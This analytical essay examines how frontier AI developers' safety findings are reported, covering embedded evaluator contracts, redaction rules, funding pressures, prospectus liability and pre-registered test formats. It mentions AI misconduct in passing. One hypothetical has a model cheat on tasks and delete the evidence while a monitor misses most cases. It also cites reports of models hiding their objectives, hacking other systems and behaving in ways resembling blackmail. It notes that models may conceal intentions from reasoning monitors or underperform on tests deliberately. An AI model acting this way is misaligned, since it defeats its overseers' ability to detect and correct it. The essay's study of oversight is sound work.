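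OpenAI announced its own program on 16 November, in the same week that California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under human control.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
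- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for success. It also expects to test how well OpenAI's monitoring works.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour.

Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and Goodfire seems closer to a supplier than an auditor.

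The table compares the three arrangements whose terms are clearest.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Code, training data, logs and model versions, within agreed models, periods and questions | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected tests and transcripts |
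| Choice of staff | Employees may speak to METR as they would to a colleague, outside the protected categories | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview | OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part |
| Approval before publication | None | None for conclusions, but restrictions on information from employees | None for the report, but no results on unreleased models |
| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and "other non-public information" |
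| Right to comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified, without revealing the content | May explain how they affect its conclusions | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

All three evaluators can tell readers that something is missing, whereas OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts required permission for this. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency", and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused.

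### Information from employees

Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it in a statement called an attestation, or if Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo has to leave out the engineer's claim, but it can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that Apollo had been unable to report something, but perhaps not that it concerned a monitor.

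Employees' claims are worth checking because an engineer may be mistaken or may know about only one team. An attestation also commits the company to a statement that others can later hold against it. But the rule is most restrictive when an employee is the only source. When Apollo asks for an attestation, it also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard, and managers might work out who said it.

OpenAI also limits who can talk to Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a Head Topics repost of an NPR report. This would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report a problem that their manager had ignored.

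### One unfavourable finding under two sets of terms

Suppose an evaluator examines 1,000 transcripts from an unreleased model's training and finds 30 in which the model cheated on a task and then deleted the evidence. The developer's monitor caught only 12 of the 30. The transcripts are confidential, and some contain details of the model's architecture.

If METR found that a monitor at Anthropic missed 18 of 30 cases, it could write up the result without asking for approval. Anthropic could require it to remove details of the architecture, but the number of missed cases doesn't seem to fall into any of the protected categories. METR could publish that number, say that Anthropic had removed some of the evidence, and give its opinion on whether the removal was justified. Readers would learn that the monitor missed 60% of the cases, but they would have to trust METR's count because they couldn't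 check the transcripts.

If Transluce found the same thing at OpenAI, it could not publish the result. Its agreement gives it access to at least one unreleased model but forbids it to publish results about such models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could press OpenAI to fix the monitor. The public might learn that the restriction had affected Transluce's conclusions, but not how often the monitor had failed.

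If OpenAI had already released the model, Transluce could include the finding in its report. OpenAI would see the report in advance and could ask Transluce to redact the transcripts. It might also ask Transluce to remove the figures, because they come from internal records and could count as "non-public information". Transluce could take any dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee.

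The ban on results about unreleased models is neutral in the sense that it stops Transluce from publishing good results as well as bad ones, but OpenAI can still publish a good result about its own model whenever it likes.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Developers have real secrets to protect. According to Reuters, they worry that embedded staff could take valuable information to rivals, as some developers prepare to go public at valuations of a trillion dollars or more. The risk is greater because there are few evaluators and they work for several developers. METR, for example, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic also says that some details of its safety work could help people misuse its models.

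An evaluator's own security could fail too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

METR's reviews partly support the developers, since METR read the passages Anthropic had removed from its sabotage reports and considered the redactions reasonable. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and important evidence about risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the developers told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. The computing estimate for Opus 4 was one such fact, and Anthropic let METR see the figure and tell readers that it had seen it. This works only if readers believe METR would have objected had the figure supported the opposite conclusion.

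The developers' concerns therefore justify some redactions, but not every rule under discussion. One proposal would have a developer's employees watch evaluators as they work. This might prevent leaks, but it would make it harder for staff to speak freely. Another would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a second at the same time. Because qualified evaluators are scarce, this could leave some developers without one.

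The phrase "other non-public information" could cover almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. OpenAI's promise not to redact Apollo's findings simply because they are unfavourable helps, but it will be hard to enforce, because most embarrassing details from inside a company are also confidential and OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead. A narrow list of protected categories seems better, because an evaluator can challenge a redaction that falls outside it.

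### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's program because no law required it and he thinks the company chose credible partners. But he says the program does not meet Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Transluce also says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI has acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than the one METR proposed in October.

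Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. An evaluator with access to Slack might find a problem it hadn't thought to ask about. Without that access, it depends on the documents and people that OpenAI has agreed to provide.

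Mother Jones adds that OpenAI set different terms for each evaluator and that the company describes the assessments as collaborations. The magazine sees both as signs that the assessments are not truly independent. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral critic, but the evaluators' own announcements confirm the main restrictions it describes.

OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the program supports its commitments under the White House Accord. That may be true, because the accord is vague, but Altman had promised more than the accord requires. OpenAI could still keep his promise if it expands access after these pilots. For now,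 Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much closer to what both chief executives described in September.

### Common standards

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out the minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI. According to Reuters, the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation.

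A common minimum would help evaluators negotiate. If they bargain separately, a developer can reject one that insists on publishing freely and choose another that accepts stricter limits, just as a bank can shop for a favourable credit rating. However, the letter can't stop an evaluator from accepting worse terms, and an evaluator may reasonably decide that limited access is better than none.

The law does little to help evaluators get access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The paper argues that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. SB 53 sets no minimum for evaluators' access, so a developer could mention a six-week visit in its transparency report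 without listing what it refused to show the evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. Each level describes how much confidence readers can place in an audit. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check a developer continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for leading developers in general and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

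If developers had to state the level of each audit, they could not give a short review of selected tests the same label as months of work with internal systems. But the evaluator would still have to decide honestly which level its access supported, and it might be reluctant to report a low level if it needed the developer's cooperation. Transluce avoids part of this problem by committing in advance to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

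The letter's demand for protection from retaliation is the hardest to satisfy, because a developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while it negotiates with the company for more access.

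## How does reporting to funders shape what is reported?

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money has to raise funds elsewhere, and its donors will want to know what their money achieved. Developers also answer to funders, since investors decide whether a company can afford to build its next model. All these funders would like to hear about failures before they pay, but some have reasons to prefer good news afterward.

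| Who reports to whom | What the funder can observe | What it can withdraw | Does it gain from learning of failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher or evaluator to a grant-maker | The proposal, the grantee's own reports, published work | The next grant | Yes, because it can move its money, but the officer who chose the project may look bad |
| Research project to a public funder | The proposal, required reports, sometimes the data | Future grants | Yes, because others can avoid repeating the work, but the agency may have to defend the spending |
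| Developer to investors | Accounts, public filings, whatever a contract allows | Money for the next funding round; shareholders can also sell | Yes before buying; afterwards, mainly if it can act before other investors find out |

### A funder that knew about every study

The best measurements come from survey research. Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme sponsored by the US National Science Foundation, runs experiments for researchers on representative samples of American adults. In *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits traced what happened to 221 of these studies. TESS had a record of each one, so they knew how many studies had been run, whereas readers of a system card usually don't know how many evaluations were run. They searched for articles and working papers, then asked the researchers whose studies they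 hadn't found what had happened to the results.

Of the studies that strongly supported their hypotheses, researchers wrote up about 96% and published about 60%. Of those that found no effect, they wrote up only 35% and published 20%. Among the studies they did write up, publication rates were similar, at about 63% for strong results and 57% for null ones, though the null results they wrote up may have been unusually interesting. Most null results were never written up, so editors had no chance to reject them.

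Franco and colleagues also collected explanations from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result. Fifteen had given up because they thought nobody would publish it, even if they found it interesting themselves. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two had published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Poor research is unlikely to explain the pattern, because reviewers had approved every proposal and TESS required samples large enough to detect an effect. TESS studies are not a random sample of social science, but Franco and colleagues doubt that the bias is milder elsewhere.

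TESS ran the surveys itself, so it could see far more than most funders, yet most null results still never became a paper. The researchers wrote for journals because their careers depended on publishing there. Franco and colleagues suggest that funders could penalize researchers who don't write up the work they paid for. The National Science Foundation already requires a short public report at the end of each grant, and it won't give a new grant to a researcher whose final reports are overdue. This makes it harder for researchers to take the money and report nothing, but they can comply by writing a few vague paragraphs.

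In AI safety research, the same habit could make models look more dangerous than they are. A developer that tests its model for deception hopes to find none and will happily publish that result, but an outside researcher who finds none may have a dull paper. Suppose 100 studies look for deception and 30 find it. If researchers published at the TESS rates, 18 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70 would appear. Deception would then be reported in 56% of the published studies, compared with 30% of all the studies conducted.

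Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI safety grants, so this is only an illustration. The real bias may be smaller, because AI researchers can post null results online without getting them accepted by a journal.

### What charities tell their donors

Charities have a longer record of reporting to private donors. For *Information Struggles* (2002), Alnoor Ebrahim studied two development charities in western India and their foreign funders. The funders preferred results that were easy to count. The charities produced some information mainly to satisfy the funders and were selective about what else they shared.

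In *Accountability Myopia* (2005), Ebrahim argued that close attention to donors' short-term demands can hinder learning. If a donor uses the same report to learn what happened and to decide on the next grant, a charity has good reason to exaggerate its successes and avoid examining its mistakes. More detailed reporting rules would not remove that reason. Ebrahim closely studied a few organizations, which can show how the pressure works but not how many charities give in to it.

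In 2008, Engineers Without Borders Canada, a charity that works mainly in Africa, began publishing a yearly failure report in which staff and volunteers described projects that had gone wrong and what they had learned. In 2011 it set up a website where other organizations could do the same. David Damberger, who had worked for the charity in Malawi, explained the value of sharing failures in a talk that year. Most of the taps in a Canadian-funded water system were broken, and an American-funded system nearby had failed in the same way about ten years earlier.

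The reports describe changes that staff made afterwards, but there seems to be no study of whether those changes improved later projects or whether donors became more or less generous. The charity kept operating through years of publishing its failures, so admitting failure does not always force a charity to close. It also chose which failures to publish, so the reports don't show what share of all its projects went wrong.

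### Who funds AI evaluators?

CNBC (2026) reports that METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Donors may pay these commitments over several years, so METR's yearly budget has probably not grown fivefold.

Under its no-payment policy, METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. It also refuses donations that employees of leading AI companies make or direct. Refusing these donations means giving up a growing amount of potential funding. Anthropic's share offering was expected to make thousands of its current and former employees millionaires on paper, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). This group includes some of the people most willing to fund AI safety work.

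People who donate to METR are often worried about AI, so METR might have trouble raising money if it kept finding nothing wrong. This pressure does not seem to have determined its results. METR agreed with Anthropic more than once that the risk of sabotage was very low. It also published a trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, which gives little reason for alarm about AI's abilities.

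Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is both a major donor to AI safety research and an investor in Anthropic, whose first large funding round he led in 2021. He has publicly supported slowing AI development, so his investment doesn't necessarily mean he wants Anthropic to look safe. But a grantee that finds a serious fault in Anthropic's models could reduce the value of its donor's shares, which is relevant when weighing its findings.

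A funder can influence when its support is disclosed. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that OpenAI used to show off its o3 model in December 2024. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) reports that Epoch revealed OpenAI's support for the project only on 20 December. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this sooner, and that it should have negotiated harder. Until then, readers who saw o3's strong result had no reason to suspect that OpenAI was connected to the test.

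Epoch AI now lists its paid work in *Support us*. The list names OpenAI as a client for FrontierMath and for a 2026 audit of its data, and Google DeepMind as a client for evaluations, though Epoch may leave out jobs worth less than $30,000. Readers can use the list to check for conflicts of interest without relying on each paper to mention them.

Clients fund some of this work themselves, without a donor. Anthropic, for example, is paying Accenture directly to embed staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to CNBC, Anthropic said there was not yet a settled way to fund independent evaluation.

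Grant-makers in AI safety rarely publish their grantees' final reports, so outsiders can't tell how often projects fail. In 2021, the researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many AI safety researchers, had made in 2018 and 2019. He judged eleven at least as successful as expected, three disappointing and three unsuccessful, and found too little information to judge the other six. The share of unsuccessful grants could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 39%, depending on how many of those six failed. A grant-maker could narrow that range by publishing one line on the outcome of every grant.

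### What Anthropic had to tell investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, had 38 pages of risk factors in a prospectus of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

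American law treats a misleading prospectus much more severely than a misleading system card. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the company misstated an important fact, or left out one that the rules required or that readers needed so that other statements would not mislead them. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For statements that a listed company makes later, buyers and sellers can normally sue only if it acted knowingly or recklessly.

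| | Prospectus | Later statements by a listed company | Transparency report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers of the shares; the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Investors whom the statement misled; the SEC | California's Attorney General |
| Does good faith protect the company? | No | Usually | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable |
| When is leaving out a fact unlawful? | If the rules required it, or if other statements mislead without it | If other statements mislead without it | If the Act required it, or if other statements mislead without it |
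| Money at stake | Up to what buyers paid | Investors' losses | Up to $1 million per violation |

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each. If the company had hidden a serious failure and news of the failure later pushed the price 10% below $83, buyers could claim up to about $8 billion. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day, so buyers at $83 had no loss to sue over.

The law also discourages a company from calling something a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Alphabet, Google's parent company, which had warned investors about privacy failures without telling them that it had already found one in its social network, Google+. Anthropic was more specific about at least one problem that had already happened. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that the company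 told investors that four of its models had hacked into other organizations' systems, and that in one case a model had read someone's private information.

Some passages in Anthropic's S-1 would be uncomfortable in any document. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The company also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

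But fear of lawsuits encourages long warnings more than precise ones. A company that lists every conceivable danger is hard to accuse of hiding one, and a reader can't tell from the list which dangers its staff worry about. Anthropic told investors that some models had shown "behavior resembling blackmail". Its system card for Claude Opus 4 had described the test and given the rate. A reader would learn more about the model's behaviour from the system card, although Anthropic faced much less liability for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal business.

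Investors also need to know only about harm that would affect them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company counts AI's dangers as costs to itself. He found that the filing has one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and nothing about workers losing their skills. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so they have little financial reason to ask whether a catastrophic accident would cost the public $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

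People who already own shares may not want bad news published at all, since it lowers the price they can sell at. *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that seven technology companies, including Nvidia and Google, took part in a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the public one. Google is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of computing power, so it would lose as both an investor and a supplier if a safety failure slowed Anthropic down. Such investors could press Anthropic privately to fix a problem while hoping it stays out of the next system card.

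OpenAI has not listed its shares but may do so as early as 2027, according to The Paypers. Fraud law already covers what it tells private investors, but the public doesn't see the documents it gives them.

Anthropic's system cards carry more legal risk now that it is a listed company. Investors could sue if they relied on a published safety result that the company knew was false. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone is not a misleading statement under the main rule against securities fraud, so Anthropic could still leave a failed test out of a card if the omission didn't make anything else in the card misleading. Its lawyers may also want fewer voluntary admissions, since the company warned in its prospectus that its own statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

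## Can the format of a report make failures harder to omit?

A developer can drop a failed test from a system card because readers don't know that it ran the test. Pre-specification is meant to prevent this by having the developer record, before it knows any results, which tests it will run and what would count as failure. Medical researchers have worked under similar rules for more than twenty years, so there is evidence of what the rules achieve and how people evade them.

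### From a plan to a denominator

For an AI safety report, pre-specification would work like this:

1. The developer lists every test it plans to run, with the version of the model, the number of runs, the method of scoring and the score that would count as failure.
2. It files the list with an outsider, such as a regulator or a public registry, who records the date.
3. It runs the tests.
4. It publishes a result for every test on the list, or says that it did not run the test.
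5. It reports every change to the plan, with the reason, and labels any extra tests as unplanned.
6. Someone outside the company compares the list with the report.

Readers can use the list of tests to check whether a system card omits any results. If the list names twelve tests and the card has nine results, readers know that three are missing and can ask why.

A plan also stops people from choosing their measure of success after seeing the results. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Researchers who named one outcome in advance would have a 5% chance of a false success.

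### Heart trials before and after registration

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body, funds large trials of treatments for heart disease. Since 2000, before publishing results, researchers have registered these trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where they must name the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 30 trials published before 2000 with 25 published later. Researchers reported that the treatment improved the main outcome in 17 (57%) of the earlier trials but only 2 (8%) of the later ones.

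Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to pick the best measure, 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have claimed a success, about the same share as before registration.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations for the drop. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so a switch to tougher comparisons doesn't explain it. Nor does the publication of failures that researchers would once have hidden, because the Institute had found that 97% of its large trials were published. But two other changes could have contributed. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to show a benefit, and the Institute had become more involved in running the trials.

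None of the earlier trials registered in advance and all of the later ones did, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have produced the same pattern. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the drop. Another reason for caution is that many researchers probably registered partway through their trials, since 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list were first funded before 2000, the year the website opened.

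Registration is not always associated with fewer significant results. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined 169 acupuncture trials that named a main outcome. About 53% of the registered trials reported a significant result on that outcome, compared with 56% of the unregistered ones. Of the trials registered before they began, 58% did.

### Accepting a study before the results

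Some psychology journals go further than registration by offering "registered reports". Before anyone knows the results, reviewers judge the research plan and the journal commits to publishing the study. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

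Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports may suffer less from selective publication, false positives, or both. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, for example when they repeat a disputed experiment, which could explain part of the gap. But the 96% success rate in standard papers is suspicious in itself. Psychologists commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If they achieved that and reported everything, at most about 80% of their papers would support their hypotheses, even if every hypothesis were true.

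A registered report also removes the reason most of the TESS researchers gave for abandoning a null result, which was that no journal would want it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a contract, signed before testing starts, that lets the evaluator publish whatever it finds.

### How researchers get round the rules

A plan restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change, but the reports of 58 trials did not meet it. Across all 67 trials, researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, or more than five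 per trial.

The COMPare team did not judge why authors had switched outcomes. The team cites an earlier review that drew on eight studies of the effects of switching and found that it favoured significant results in half of the trials.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, and the *New England Journal* said that it uses its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Outsiders could use the public plans to find the discrepancies, but they could not make anyone correct them.

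Researchers can also file the plan late. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* examined trials in journals on digestive and liver disease and found that 63 of the 312 registered trials (20%) were registered retrospectively. This would be a bigger problem for AI. A heart trial takes years, so a researcher who registers at the start can't know the result, but a developer can run many AI tests in an afternoon, see how the model does, and then file the plan. The filing date wouldn't show whether the developer had already run the tests, but an embedded evaluator with access to the logs could check.

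The simplest evasion is to register a trial and never post the results. US law requires sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) concluded in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov* that compliance was poor and not improving, probably because regulators did not enforce the law. Sponsors posted only 41% of results on time, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *Study Shows More Than Half of United States Clinical Trials Fail* (2020). The share was 64% including late results, according to InSight+'s *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*.

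Universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule more often than companies did. They usually have less money at stake in a result, so neglect probably explains many of the missing reports. An AI regulator should likewise not assume that every gap in a system card is an attempt to hide something.

### What monitoring and penalties add

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day for missing clinical trial results. By April 2026 it had never collected a fine, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*, and 29.6% of the studies probably covered by the law still had no posted results. The agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and 8 formal ones since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. It had rejected a petition for fines but agreed to publish the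 preliminary notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

When the FDA did threaten a particular company, the company tended to comply. Acceleron Pharma had published the results of a failed cancer drug trial in a paywalled journal, but posted them on the government website only after the FDA sent it the first formal notice in 2021. In 2022 the FDA warned Ocugen that it had not posted the results of a trial in which its eye drug missed the main goals, and the company posted them within the 30 days allowed. These are only two cases, but they suggest that a letter naming one company and one missing result works better than a general duty to report.

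The FDA has become more active this year. On 30 March it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Even a poorly enforced duty to report may do some good. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in 2020 that about 90% of the universities' trials that were due to report had no results on the American website. The US law covered almost none of these trials. In the DeVito study, which looked at trials the law did cover, 36% were missing results. The comparison exaggerates the law's effect, because British universities had little reason to use an American website and may have published their results elsewhere.

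The registry also lets outsiders do some of the regulator's work. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker from the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists overdue trials by sponsor because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Nobody could build such a tracker for AI safety tests today, because there is no public list of which results are due. With a list, the checking would be manageable, since COMPare's researchers needed between one and seven hours per trial and only a few large developers release leading AI models.

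### Four formats for AI

Researchers have proposed several standard formats for reporting AI tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who did it and who paid. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary to display wherever people can get the model. METR uses an assurance checklist, in which a developer attests to facts that the evaluator cannot check for itself.

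| Format | What the writer must report |
|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 items in six groups: the threat and the results that would confirm or rule it out; how the developer built and scored the test; model version, active safeguards and elicitation; scores, uncertainty and number of runs; human or other comparison; conclusions, what would have disproved them, and whether the developer registered this in advance |
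| Audit Cards | Who the evaluators are; what they tested; how; their access, time and money; who chose and paid them; who reviewed the work. Throughout, the reasons for choices, the assumptions and the limitations |
| EvalCards | Types of input and output tested; languages tested; each ability and safety test with its measure, its score under a standard prompt, and scores under other prompts; footnotes |
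| METR's checklist | Whether the developer can confirm each of a list of assumptions about the model and its training, with a brief explanation |

Developers' reports fall well short of the first two. Reed and colleagues could apply 23 STREAM items to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly met 16 of these items, and none met the other seven. Some gaps would be easy to close, because one company had already published what another left out. For a virology test, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

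Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if the account was minimal and 2 if it was thorough. The average was 0.86. Reports did best on acknowledging limitations (1.30) and worst on disclosing who had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15). They averaged 0.35 on describing access to the model. A report could earn full marks by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why, so the scores measure candour rather than quality. Google DeepMind's four reports ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, which suggests that the company had no fixed reporting standard.

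All the reports in both counts predate the formats, so the scores show that a standard is needed but not whether developers would follow one.

Neither STREAM nor EvalCards requires developers to report how many tests they ran in total. A developer could run ten tests, fully describe only the best three, and still satisfy every STREAM item. EvalCards deliberately covers only whatever tests developers have run, without requiring completeness, so that small teams will use the format. An average can also hide a failure. The sample EvalCard for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a single safety score of 80.6, which combines six sets of questions. If that score is a simple average, a model that scored 90 on five sets and 34 on the sixth would get almost the same number.

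### When the evaluator has to ask

An outside evaluator may not know which facts are missing. METR's checklist, which it used with OpenAI for GPT-5 before using it with Anthropic, asks the developer to confirm the assumptions that METR's conclusions depend on. For instance, the developer must say whether:

- it trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability
- the model has special features that METR doesn't know about
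- staff ever saw the model deliberately doing badly on a test
- the company is withholding any other information that researchers would consider essential.

The last question is the most useful against selective disclosure, because a developer that answers it cannot omit a failure without making a false statement.

METR reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but the model may learn to hide those signs if its developer penalizes it in training for what it writes there. Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report. A yes-or-no form alone would not have prompted that revision.

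METR also tried to check the answers with Anthropic's staff. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the answers, and arranged private interviews with people who had not yet read them. It completed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. Anthropic's answers are not public, so readers know which questions METR asked but have to trust its judgement of the replies.

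### One safeguard test, reported twice

The developer, the test and all the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a system card says:

"In our final round of testing, the model's safeguards blocked more than 95% of attempts to get help with writing malicious software."

A full entry for the same test might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plan filed | 1 March, with an outside evaluator, before the first run |
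| Planned test | Five runs of 200 attempts each, all on the version for release |
| Threshold | Failure if more than 5% of all attempts get through |
| Model version | Runs 1–4: version A. Run 5: version B, with a repaired filter. The developer released version B |
| Attempts that got through | 11, 18, 15, 16 and 9 |
| Result | Failure on the planned measure: 69 of 1,000 (6.9%). Version A: 60 of 800 (7.5%). Version B: 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
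| Elicitation effort | Two staff testers, 40 hours in total, free to rephrase a request after a refusal; no outside specialists |
| Deviations | The developer repaired the filter after run 4. It skipped a second planned test, 100 hours of attacks by outside specialists, to meet the release date |
| Redactions | The wording of the successful attempts, which attackers could copy. The outside evaluator has read them and confirms the counts |

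The sentence in the card is true, since the final round blocked 95.5% of attempts. But in every earlier run, the share of attempts that got through was above the 5% limit. The repair may have worked, or the last run may have been lucky. If the repair had changed nothing and 7.5% of attempts still got through on average, nine or fewer would get through in about 6% of 200-attempt runs. A careful reader would want more runs on version B and ask what the outside specialists might have found.

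The entry is also fairer to the developer because, unlike the single sentence, it shows that staff found a fault and tried to fix it before release.

### What the fields cost

Publishing some details could help an attacker or a competitor. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing a statement from that party in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest the same for elicitation methods, and would let developers print a sample question with the dangerous parts removed. Publishing the number of runs and failures reveals much less. An attacker who reads that 4.5% of attempts get through learns that repeated attempts are worthwhile, but could discover this without the report.

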